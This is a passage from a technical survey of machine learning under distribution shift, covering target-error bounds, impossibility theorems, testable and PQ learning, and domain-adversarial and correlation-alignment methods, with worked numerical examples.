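Detectron trained classifiers to disagree in much the same way, but used them to detect a harmful shift rather than to bound the error. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound depends on an assumption they do not prove, that the critic is at least as damaging to f as the true labelling rule y* is. They argue that this is plausible because the critic is chosen to disagree with f, whereas y* is not. They also cite evidence that the class of critics is rich enough to contain rules close to y*. Because maximising the number of disagreements directly is impractical, they train the critic with a smooth "disagreement loss", and must also assume that the critic it finds is still damaging enough.

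The cut-off example on which Detectron failed also violates this assumption. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the target inputs lie between 11 and 15. The learned cut-off of 0 makes no source errors but is wrong about every target input. A critic from the same class can disagree with it on all the target inputs only by moving its cut-off above them, and it then also disagrees on half of the source inputs. The critic's discrepancy is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the supposed bound on target error is 50%, when the true error is 100%.

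### How large the bounds are for neural networks

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveyed 25 published bounds on target error and found that none of the papers that proved them had computed the whole bound. In 22 of the bounds, at least one term cannot be estimated without target labels, even under covariate shift with overlap. The other three use density ratios or a distance between input distributions in place of λ.

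To get numbers for neural networks, the team turned to *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which replace the VC dimension with a measure of how much training changed the network. The analyst chooses a prior distribution π over the network's weights before seeing the data and a posterior distribution ρ afterwards. The bound is for the average error of networks drawn from ρ, and it grows with the KL divergence between ρ and π. With n labelled source examples and density ratios that never exceed B, the version based on importance weighting is

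R_Q(ρ) ≤ (1/γ) · weighted source error of ρ + B · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/η)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n),

for any γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With γ = ½, B = 11 and 50,000 examples, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of no more than about 224. Ordinary training moves a network's weights much too far from an uninformed prior for that.

The remedy is to use some of the data to choose the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on part of the source sample and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained for five more epochs on the whole sample, centred the posterior on the final weights, and computed the bound from the examples they had not used for the prior.

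They tested four bounds on two tasks, using three kinds of network. One task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with plain digits and digits on coloured backgrounds mixed in different proportions in source and target. The other was to recognise chest X-rays without findings, using images from two collections, with 246,072 images in the source and 89,696 in the target. Both tasks satisfied covariate shift and overlap by design, with a largest weight of about 11, and they assumed the weights were known exactly.

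| Bound | How the shift enters | Result with priors chosen from data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Difference in how often two networks drawn from ρ disagree, plus a term that needs target labels | Tightest overall |
| Importance weighting | Each example's loss multiplied by its own weight | Close behind, and needs no target labels |
| Multiplicative | Error shared by two networks multiplied by the largest weight | Generally looser |
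| MMD | Kernel distance between source and target inputs added on | MMD between the raw images dominates at first |

Without priors chosen from data, all four bounds were above 1, and so vacuous, even on these simple tasks. With such priors, some fell below 1. The additive bound's advantage depends on target labels, which the team used to calculate one of its terms but an analyst would not have. The multiplicative bound is loose because it treats every mistake as if it had the largest weight. If two networks make the same mistake on 5% of source inputs, multiplying by a factor of 11 gives 55%.

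The bounds were not tight enough to decide when to stop, since the lowest bound and the lowest target error came at different points in training. The bounds tended to be lower for the kinds of network that performed better, but the team wanted more evidence before recommending the bounds for choosing between models.

These were favourable conditions. In the running example, the density ratio is unbounded, so both bounds that use B are infinite. *Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings* (Breitholtz, 2025) still describes predicting how well models generalise under distribution shift as an open problem.

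### A bound that uses target labels

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, propose a bound whose every term can be estimated. Earlier bounds that include concept shift compare the source and target rules at the same input. If part of the target lies where the source has no inputs, the source rule is undefined there. Chen and Xia therefore pair source inputs with target inputs using *optimal transport*, which looks for the pairing with the smallest average distance, and compare the labels within each pair. (They use a slightly smoothed version that makes the best pairing unique.) The bound is

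R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L_f L′ · (average distance within pairs) + L · (average difference between label distributions within pairs),

where L_f limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the output and the label. It covers regression, classification with many classes, and noisy labels.

The average distance is approximately the Wasserstein distance discussed in the section on harmful shifts, so estimates of it from samples are much too large in high dimensions. Chen and Xia split each sample in half, measure the distance between two halves from the same domain, and use that distance to correct the estimate.

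In the running example, suppose β has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the loss is absolute error. A linear model that has learned β exactly has an average error of 0.80 in both domains. If β is perpendicular to δ, the bound is 0.80 + 3.16 + 0 = 3.96. If β points along δ, the last term also becomes 3.16 and the bound rises to 7.12. That term is supposed to measure concept shift, but here it grows because the inputs within a pair differ and so their labels do too, even though the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed.

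Chen and Xia tested the bound on measurements of how mutations affect the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. They trained a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families, using 20 features, and computed the bound and the error for each of the other 179. Overall, the errors lay just below the bounds. However, computing the last term requires labelled target data, and a random sample of such data would be enough to estimate the model's error directly. The bound is therefore mainly useful for indicating how much of an error comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels, though the example shows that it can attribute error to the wrong one.

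### Which assumptions are enough

If the divergence and λ are both small, a learner that minimises source error is guaranteed low target error, given enough data. Its source error is at most slightly above that of h*, which is no more than λ, so its target error is at most about ½ d(P, Q) + 2λ. The learner does not need unlabelled target inputs, which only help an analyst check whether the divergence is small.

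*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition for any learner without target labels. A replacement would have been particularly useful for the condition on λ, which we cannot measure. Redko and colleagues include these results in their list of five impossibility theorems.

A simple example shows why covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. 2N points on a line alternate between the target and the source, starting with the target, and each domain is uniform over its N points. The hypothesis class contains the thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right. The source points are all labelled 0, and the target points are either all labelled 0 or all labelled 1.

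- **The divergence is tiny.** Two thresholds disagree on the points between their cut-offs. Because source and target points alternate, any such interval contains nearly equal numbers of each, differing by at most one. Half the divergence is therefore 1/N, or 0.001 for N = 1,000.
- **Covariate shift holds in both cases.** No point belongs to both domains, so the target labels cannot contradict the source labels.
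- **H contains a perfect predictor for each target.** If the cut-off lies to the left of all the points, the threshold predicts 0 everywhere, and if it lies to the right of them, the threshold predicts 1 everywhere.
- **The data are the same.** As with targets A and B in the first section, the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. Its errors on them add up to 1, so one is at least ½.

More data would not help. The cases differ only in λ, which is 0 if the target labels are 0 and 1 − 1/N if they are 1. The argument would hardly change if each point had a tiny probability in the other domain, as long as the samples were too small to contain these rare points.

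High-dimensional data often have the same property as this construction. If there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the two samples are unlikely to share any. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that any labels in the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption has consequences only if the labelling rule also behaves similarly at nearby inputs.

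Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.99. The best threshold classifier for the source predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it. Its source error is 1%, and it predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting the source towards the target leaves only the examples above 0.99, whose labels are 1, so the reweighted learner predicts 1 for the whole target. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. In both cases λ is at most 0.02.

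The second case as described violates covariate shift, because source and target inputs above 0.99 have different labels. The proof satisfies the assumption by replacing the inputs in that region with alternating source and target points, as in the first construction. The learner then cannot tell the two targets apart, and neither ordinary training nor reweighting is safe.

### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

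These constructions rely on target inputs that the source practically never contains. We might hope that overlap would fix the problem, but Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that it can still take an impossible amount of data. Their result allows the learner a great deal: covariate shift holds, the density ratio never exceeds 2, and a known class of VC dimension 1 contains a perfect predictor for the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the theorem as follows. For any finite set of N possible inputs, there is such a class for which no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − η if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

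√[ (1 − 2(ε + η)) N ]

inputs, where ε + η < ½.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. The inputs are all strings of d bits. A random half of them are labelled 1 and the rest are labelled 0. The source is uniform over all strings, and the target is uniform over either the strings labelled 1 or those labelled 0. The class H contains only two predictors, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them is perfect for the target.

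A single target label would show which one it is. Without target labels, the learner has to find a string that occurs in both samples, because the source label of any other string gives no information about the target strings. As in the two-sample problem with strings, finding one typically takes about 2^(d/2) strings. For ε = η = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 77% of that number, or about 10¹⁵⁰ strings when d = 1,000.

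Someone who knew the density ratio could solve the problem with one source example of weight 2, because every target string has the same label as that example. The shift is mild by the measures in the section on reweighting, since the effective sample size is half the number of source examples. The only difficulty is estimating the weights. This case also agrees with the theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. The divergence is 0 because the two predictors disagree on every input in both domains, and λ is ½ because each predictor is wrong on half of the source inputs.

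Ben-David and Urner also prove that, in certain settings, a learner can nearly match the lower bound with samples that consist mostly of unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. The number of labelled source examples then depends only on the VC dimension, as it does without a shift. In the example, a learner could take a few labelled source strings and collect target strings until one matched one of them, but for d = 1,000 a match would still never turn up in practice.

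The problem also disappears if the known class fits the source perfectly instead of the target. A learner can then make its source error arbitrarily small, and if the density ratio is at most 2, its target error is at most twice its source error.

Real labelling rules are usually more regular than a random assignment of labels to strings. Ben-David describes a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification that assumes covariate shift, a limited density ratio and a labelling rule that rarely changes abruptly where inputs are common. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, but one term shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of source examples and d is the input dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, halving that term takes about 10³⁰¹ times as much data.

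All these lower bounds describe the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead treats the source, the target and the labelling rule as random draws from a known distribution. It proves that any learner's risk is at least as large as a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the target labels after the learner has seen its data. In the example with strings, if both targets are equally likely and no string occurs in both samples, both labels remain equally likely for each target string, and no learner can expect an error below 50%.

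## Learners that certify their error or refuse to predict

The impossibility results above concern learners that must always return a predictor. A learner that may refuse can avoid them, as long as it doesn't refuse when nothing has changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such a model. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a predictor h, and with high probability it must meet two conditions:

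- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the target error of h is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. The model makes no assumptions about the target inputs. Its basic version assumes that some predictor in H makes no mistakes in either domain, so the joint error λ is 0. When λ is positive, soundness allows an error of up to a constant times λ, plus ε.

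The learner could test whether the two input distributions are equal, but this can take exponentially many samples, as in the random strings example. It could also estimate the HΔH-divergence and accept if it is small. The VC dimension bounds the number of samples this needs, but Stavropoulos notes in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift* that testing whether the divergence is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so an efficient learner needs a different check.

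### Matching moments

A *moment* is the average of a product of coordinates, such as E[x₁] or E[x₁x₂²], and its degree is the number of factors. Klivans and colleagues' general method assumes that the source inputs have a known distribution, such as N(0, I), and codes the labels as 1 and −1. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the target's moments up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them is not close to the corresponding source moment.
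3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the source labels by least squares, and predict the sign of p(x).

If two polynomials have degree k, the square of their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. For example, if two straight lines differ by a + bx, their average squared difference is a² + 2ab E[x] + b² E[x²]. Suppose the source is N(0, 1) and the target takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and mean square 1, so the average is a² + b² in both, although the distributions are completely different. The average absolute difference can still differ between them. For a = 0 and b = 1, it is 0.80 in the source and 1 in the target.

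The true rule f is not a polynomial, so the proof needs two polynomials of degree k that enclose it, with p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every possible x. A polynomial that approximated f only on typical source inputs could be far from f where the target inputs lie. Let ‖g‖_Q be the square root of the average of g² over the target. Since f lies between the two polynomials,

‖p − f‖_Q ≤ ‖p − p_low‖_Q + ‖p_up − p_low‖_Q.

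Both terms on the right compare polynomials, so each has nearly the same value in the source as in the target. In the source, the first term is small because p fits the labels well, and the second is small if the enclosing polynomials are close together. The sign of p can be wrong only where p and f differ by at least 1, so the target error is at most ‖p − f‖²_Q.

Moment matching rejects the shift in the running example. For a linear function a·x with a along δ, the average square is 11 times as large in the target as in the source, so the average squared difference between two linear functions can grow by the same factor. The check also takes a lot of computation, because in 1,000 dimensions there are about 500,000 moments of degree up to 2 and 42 billion of degree up to 4.

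### Checking where the labels are uncertain

Learning theorists call linear classifiers *halfspaces*, because each predicts 1 on one side of a flat boundary. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, Klivans and colleagues describe a learner that checks where the target inputs fall instead of comparing moments. It first uses the source data to narrow the candidate halfspaces to a small range. The inputs on which these candidates disagree form the *disagreement region*. If the true rule is among them, the learner can err only inside this region, so its target error is at most the share of target inputs that fall there. The learner counts the target inputs in the region and accepts if there are few enough.

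In the running example with ε = 0.1, suppose the region may contain at most 5% of source inputs. Source inputs lie about 31.6 from the origin, so even a tiny tilt of the boundary changes some of their labels. The region contains about 79 times as many inputs as any single alternative gets wrong, so the learner must find the boundary to within 0.06% error. This takes about 1.6 million labelled examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

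With that accuracy, the learner can accept the shift. If β is perpendicular to δ, about 5% of target inputs fall in the region, the same share as in the source. If β points along δ, the shift moves inputs away from the boundary, and only about 0.03% fall in the region. The learner can then certify an error below 10%, whereas the divergence bound gave 89%. The certified bound is lower because the source labels rule out most of the pairs of classifiers that the divergence includes.

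The method fails if the boundary can be far from the origin. Suppose the true rule predicts 1 only beyond a boundary at distance √1,000 in an unknown direction. Almost every source input then has the label −1, so the learner can't infer the direction from the data. A boundary at the same distance in any other direction fits equally well, so every input further than √1,000 from the origin is in the disagreement region. About half of the source inputs are that far away, so the learner would reject a target identical to the source.

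Klivans and colleagues' solution is to combine the two methods. Stavropoulos gives a simplified version for a boundary at distance τ in the direction w:

- **Near boundary.** If τ is at most 1/√ε, the learner recovers w from the average of label times input, which points along w for Gaussian inputs. The length of this average shrinks like exp(−τ²/2), so the data needed grow exponentially with τ². The learner then checks the disagreement region.
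- **Far boundary.** If τ is larger, the learner predicts the common label everywhere. It needs to know only that few target inputs lie beyond the boundary, and their share is at most E_Q[(w·x)²]/τ². If the target's second moments match the source's, this is about 1/τ², which is less than ε.

For example, at most about 1% of such a target can lie beyond a boundary 10 standard deviations from the mean, whatever the boundary's direction. The simplified learner's running time grows like 2^(1/ε), ignoring constants in the exponent. Matching moments of degree around log(1/ε) reduces the running time for small ε.

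### Running times and lower bounds

The table gives running times for different hypothesis classes. An intersection of ℓ halfspaces predicts 1 only where all ℓ of them do, and a decision tree tests single coordinates in sequence. "Uniform" means the uniform distribution over strings of d values, each 1 or −1. O(·) hides constants, and Õ(·) also hides logarithms. The fifth row comes from Stavropoulos and the others from Klivans and colleagues.

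| Hypothesis class | Source inputs | λ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | any | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | 0 | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | any | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | any | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian | 0 | d^Õ(log 1/ε) · (ℓ/ε)^O(ℓ³) |
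| Decision trees of size s | uniform | any | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

With d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and every hidden factor set to 1, the second row gives 1,000^2.3, or about 8 million steps, and the third gives 1,000^100, or 10³⁰⁰. A hidden factor of 3 in the exponent would turn the 8 million into 5 × 10²⁰. Even the polynomial in the first row is large, because the theorem behind it requires a number of target inputs proportional to d⁴/ε². At 95% confidence, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times an unspecified constant.

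A lemma in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) helps explain why some shifts are so hard to detect. Suppose the target distribution is Gaussian in every direction but one, and along that unknown direction it matches only the first k moments of a Gaussian. To detect this shift, an algorithm that uses the data only through averages must either measure some of them to within an error that shrinks like d^(−0.1k), for fixed k, or measure a number of averages exponential in some power of d.

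For some classes, no testable learner is efficient. A rule on strings of bits is *monotone* if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for uniform source inputs and ε of at most 0.1, a testable learner for monotone rules needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when d is large. The same holds for convex sets with Gaussian source inputs. For d = 10,000, the bound is about 10¹²⁰ examples. Ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d steps, or about 10³⁰, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε.

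The random strings used earlier show why this is difficult. Suppose the target is uniform over a large random set of strings unknown to the learner. Until strings repeat, the target sample looks like a source sample, so the learner has to accept. But monotonicity relates the labels of two strings only if one has a 1 everywhere the other does. For two random strings of 1,000 bits, the chance of this is about 10⁻¹²⁵. The source labels therefore give practically no information about the target labels, so the learner can only guess on a target it has accepted.

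No learner can avoid the dependence on λ either. If the target inputs match the source, the learner must accept even if all the labels are reversed, as in target B from the first section. In that case λ is 1, and a learner that predicts well when the rule is unchanged has an error near 1. Klivans and colleagues conclude that for classes containing the opposite of each predictor, no learner can guarantee an error of at most cλ + ε when c is below 1 and ε is small enough.

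The moment-matching theorem guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, which is uninformative once λ exceeds about 3%. The learner cannot measure λ, so its acceptance is not evidence that the labelling rule has stayed the same. For example, it would accept the houses sold after a price boom, since they are the same houses as before.

### Rejecting single inputs

A hospital that receives a few images from an unfamiliar scanner may want predictions for all the others. *PQ learning*, named after the two distributions, allows this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced the model, in which the learner returns a predictor h and a set S of inputs for which it will make predictions. Both of the following must be small:

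- the probability that a target input is in S and h gets it wrong
- the probability that a source input is outside S

The definition limits rejections in the source rather than the target because the target may consist entirely of inputs that no one could label from the source data. The share of target inputs rejected is at most the share of source inputs rejected plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two distributions.

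Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that H contains the true rule for both domains. It works as follows:

1. Train h to make no mistakes on the source sample.
2. Find another predictor c in H that agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, reject all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

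Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule is one of the candidates for c, so when the algorithm stops, the unrejected points that h misclassifies make up at most a fraction ε of the target sample. The algorithm never rejects a source training example, and with enough data it rarely rejects new source examples.

Detectron failed in an example where the true rule was an interval but the hypothesis class H contained only cut-offs. If H instead contains all intervals, some that fit the source extend past the target inputs, and others stop where the source inputs end. Rejectron finds one of each and rejects the whole target because the two disagree on every target input.

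Flexible classes need a lot of data. A linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions can fit any labels on 500 inputs from each domain, so Rejectron rejects every target input in the sample, even if nothing has shifted. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem requires about 60 million inputs from each domain to guarantee a target error of 10% and a source rejection rate of 5%. The error bound shrinks like √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples from each domain. Without a shift, it would shrink like V/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on the √(V/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

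If the best predictor in H has an error of η in each domain, no PQ learner can guarantee that both the target error and the source rejection rate are below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

### The two models are equally hard without assumptions about the source

Turning a PQ learner into a testable learner is straightforward. The testable learner rejects the whole target if the PQ learner would reject more than a small share of it, and otherwise accepts it and predicts on every input. Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a testable learner can also be turned into a PQ learner, with a polynomial increase in running time. This direction seems harder because a learner that rejects the whole target does not identify which inputs caused the rejection.

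A testable learner that rejects has distinguished target from source using m inputs. Suppose m = 1,000 and the learner accepts 99% of source samples and 10% of target samples. If we replace the inputs in a source sample with target inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 89 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement must lower it by at least 0.089 points. Fixing the other 999 inputs at that step gives a test that distinguishes source from target using a single input, slightly better than chance.

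Patel and colleagues combine many such weak tests, each of which sends an input to one of two branches, until each region of inputs is one of three kinds. In some regions, the testable learner accepts, so its predictor is reliable. Others contain almost only target inputs, and the new learner refuses to predict in them. The rest contain almost only source inputs, so mistakes there hardly affect the target error.

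The construction runs the testable learner on parts of the source distribution, and part of a Gaussian is not a Gaussian, so a learner that works only for Gaussian inputs may fail. The equivalence therefore applies to learners that work for every source distribution. Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard under that requirement, so testable learning is too. For halfspaces, testable learning is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces from ordinary data, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method even for an intersection of two. It is therefore hard to drop the Gaussian assumption completely and keep the learner efficient.

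Assuming Gaussian inputs is a serious limitation, since mammograms and census records are not Gaussian. Patel and colleagues show that the learner does not need this assumption if it can query the label of any input it constructs. It can then draw Gaussian inputs itself and recover the boundary from their labels. With images, however, such inputs would look like random noise, which a radiologist could not label.

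### Accepting harmless shifts

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the input distributions are identical, so a moment-matching test can reject a target that has barely changed. Suppose one target input in a million moves to a distance of 10,000 from the origin, always in the same direction. The mean square in that direction rises from 1 to about 101, although no classifier's error can change by more than one in a million.

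Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove such outliers before fitting the polynomial. Their algorithm finds a polynomial whose average square is much larger in the target than in the source, then removes the inputs where the square exceeds a threshold, chosen so that nearly all the removed inputs are outliers. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. The resulting testable learners accept whenever the total variation distance is at most about ε. The same technique gave the first PQ learners for Gaussian source inputs whose running time is not exponential in a power of d. For halfspaces with λ = 0, the running time is d^O(log 1/ε), as in testable learning.

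This tolerance doesn't cover the running example, where the total variation distance is 0.886. Stavropoulos describes *universal* learners for halfspaces that also accept some large shifts. They must accept if, for every direction v of length 1, the target satisfies

E_Q[(v·x)⁴] ≤ C and P_Q(|v·x| ≤ r) ≤ C·r for every r > 0.

The first condition limits how many inputs lie far from the origin, and the second limits how many lie close to any boundary through the origin. The running example satisfies both with C = 163. A larger C loosens the limit on the share of inputs beyond a distant boundary, so the learner has to recover boundaries farther from the origin, which takes more data.

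### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends testable learning to networks that predict a number. Their outputs change continuously with the input, so they are easier to approximate with polynomials than classifiers are, and the method requires weaker assumptions about the source distribution than earlier work did. The source can be any distribution in which extreme inputs are rare enough, though the faster algorithms also require bounded inputs and a further condition on their moments.

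Listing every moment would take too long, so the faster algorithms use a kernel. They build a short list of features from samples of both domains and compare how these features vary together in fresh source and target samples. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the largest possible label. For a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, the running time includes a factor of 2^O(1/ε), and deeper networks take longer.

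Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that these learners also need some limit on how large the target labels can be, at least on average. Without one, a very rare target input could have a label so large that it dominated the squared error, and the learner could not detect this from unlabelled samples. The learner has to assume that the limit holds, because it never sees the target labels.

### Experiments on handwritten letters

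The main results on testable learning are theorems about error and running time, not experiments. For PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small test on real images. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and used two targets. Half of each target consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capital letters in one target and, in the other, slightly altered copies of images that a classifier had got wrong, with 3,000 copies for each letter.

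They used a simplified version of their algorithm that trained one classifier to separate source from target and rejected the inputs that looked most like the target. On both targets, some threshold gave few errors among the accepted images while rejecting few source images. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain from source data alone, had an error rate of 0.8% on the target with capitals but 77% on the one with altered copies. Each copy looks much like an ordinary letter, so a score computed from one image at a time can miss it, but comparing the two samples can detect thousands of nearly identical new images.

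The experiment supports using unlabelled target data to decide when to abstain, but the theorem for the full algorithm does not cover the version tested. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning to make up for unrepresentative training data. Commercial systems that classified gender from photographs were much less accurate for people with darker skin, probably because they had been trained mainly on lighter-skinned faces. A PQ learner might reject many of the people the training data had left out, and collecting more representative data would serve them better.

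## Representations made to look the same in both domains

The divergence between two domains depends on which features a model uses. In the running example, the source and target inputs differ only along the direction of δ. If we delete each input's component in that direction, the remaining 999 dimensions have the same distribution in both domains. Features with this property form an *invariant representation*. Several methods train a neural network to find one, using labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

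### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known method is *domain-adversarial training*, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, derive from the distance bound. Their network, DANN, has three parts:

- The *feature extractor* turns each input into a list of features.
- The *label predictor* computes class probabilities from the features.
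- The *domain classifier* uses the same features to estimate whether the input came from the source or the target.

Let L_y be the label predictor's average loss on the source examples, and L_d the sum of the domain classifier's average losses on the source and target inputs. The objective is

E = L_y − κ L_d,

where κ sets the importance of alignment. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it by minimising its own loss. Training aims for a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result alone. The features should then be good enough to classify source examples but no help in telling the domains apart.

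Standard training software minimises a loss, so applying it to L_d would make the features of the two domains easier to separate. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solves this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −κ in the backward pass. If increasing one of the extractor's weights would help the domain classifier, the reversed gradient decreases that weight instead, unless a stronger gradient from the label loss increases it.

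In the image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised κ from 0 towards 1 during training, because the domain classifier is unreliable at first. κ reached 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. For smaller experiments, they chose κ by *reverse validation*, which needs no target labels. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target inputs, and trained a second classifier on those labels, adapting from the target back to the source. They kept the settings for which the second classifier did best on held-out source examples.

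The table shows target accuracy on images. MNIST-M consists of handwritten digits blended into colour photographs.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52% | 77% | 96% |
| Computer-generated numbers to photographed house numbers | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| Photographed house numbers to MNIST | 55% | 74% | 99% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs to real ones | 79% | 89% | 100% |

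The method failed when adapting from MNIST to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. Gains on product reviews were small. For a network with one hidden layer, average accuracy over 12 pairs of product categories was 76.1% without adaptation and 76.3% with it.

### Matching kernels and covariances

Other methods replace the domain classifier with a fixed measure of distance. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) uses MMD, the kernel distance from the section on two-sample tests. It starts from a trained image network, freezes the first three layers, fine-tunes the next two, and adds an MMD penalty to the last three, where features are most specific to the original task. It combines several kernels, so it does not depend on a single choice of bandwidth.

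*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) compares covariances. For features with d dimensions and covariance matrices C_P and C_Q, Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add the penalty

‖C_P − C_Q‖² / (4d²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is simpler to optimise than an adversarial loss. But it would be zero for the raw inputs of the running example, where both covariance matrices are the identity and only the means differ. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. In a deep network, a shift in the mean of the inputs can still change the covariance of later features.

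Any such penalty must be combined with the label loss, because a network that mapped every input to the same point would align the domains perfectly but be useless for classification. Sun and Saenko chose the weight of the penalty so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. They tested the method on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam. Over all six source-target pairs, average accuracy was 70.1% without adaptation, 71.3% with the MMD method and 72.1% with Deep CORAL. When they left out the penalty in one of these experiments, the distance between the covariances grew to more than 100 times its value with the penalty.

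### The term that alignment can increase

For a feature extractor g and a label predictor h, the distance bound becomes

R_Q(h∘g) ≤ R_P(h∘g) + ½ d(P_g, Q_g) + λ_g,

where P_g and Q_g are the distributions of the features and λ_g is the smallest joint error of any label predictor that uses them. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms. Ganin and colleagues note that the target error can be low only if the third is low too, but nothing in the objective controls it. λ_g depends on the features, and when g merges inputs that need different labels, λ_g rises.

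In the running example, suppose the label is 1 when β·x > 0 and g deletes the component along δ. If β is perpendicular to δ, g removes no useful information, and the bound for the correct classifier falls from 89% to 0. If β points in a random direction, the deleted component affects the labels only slightly. The best source classifier on the remaining features has an error of about 1% in the source and 4% in the target, and λ_g is about 4%. The bound falls from 89% to 5%, but the true target error rises from 0 to 4%. If β points along δ, the remaining features contain no information about the label.

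Accuracy can also improve without a smaller divergence. Ganin and colleagues also tested features from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. Earlier work had found that these features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did, but they raised the average accuracy of an ordinary network from 76.1% to 80.3%. Adding domain-adversarial training reduced the estimated divergence and brought accuracy to 81.3%.

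The divergence in the bound also differs from the one that corresponds to the domain classifier's loss. Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond H-Divergence* that the adversarial loss corresponds to the *Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence*. In bits, the JS divergence is 1 minus the lowest average log loss that any domain classifier could achieve on equal numbers of source and target inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

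Shui and colleagues give two examples with threshold classifiers. When source and target points alternate along a line, as in the impossibility proof described earlier, the JS divergence is 1 but the HΔH-divergence is almost 0. In the other example, the points 1, 2 and 3 have equal probability in the source and probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ in the target. The JS divergence is 0.02, but half the HΔH-divergence is 0.17.

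The adversarial loss is still useful for the bound despite the mismatch, because half the HΔH-divergence is at most about 1.2 times the square root of the JS divergence. If training reduces the JS divergence to zero, the HΔH-divergence is zero too. But the adversarial loss can penalise differences that affect no label predictor in H, and removing these may increase λ_g for no benefit. The reasoning also assumes that the domain classifier is flexible enough. Ganin and colleagues require it to be able to represent every label predictor, since otherwise it could miss differences that affect the predictions.

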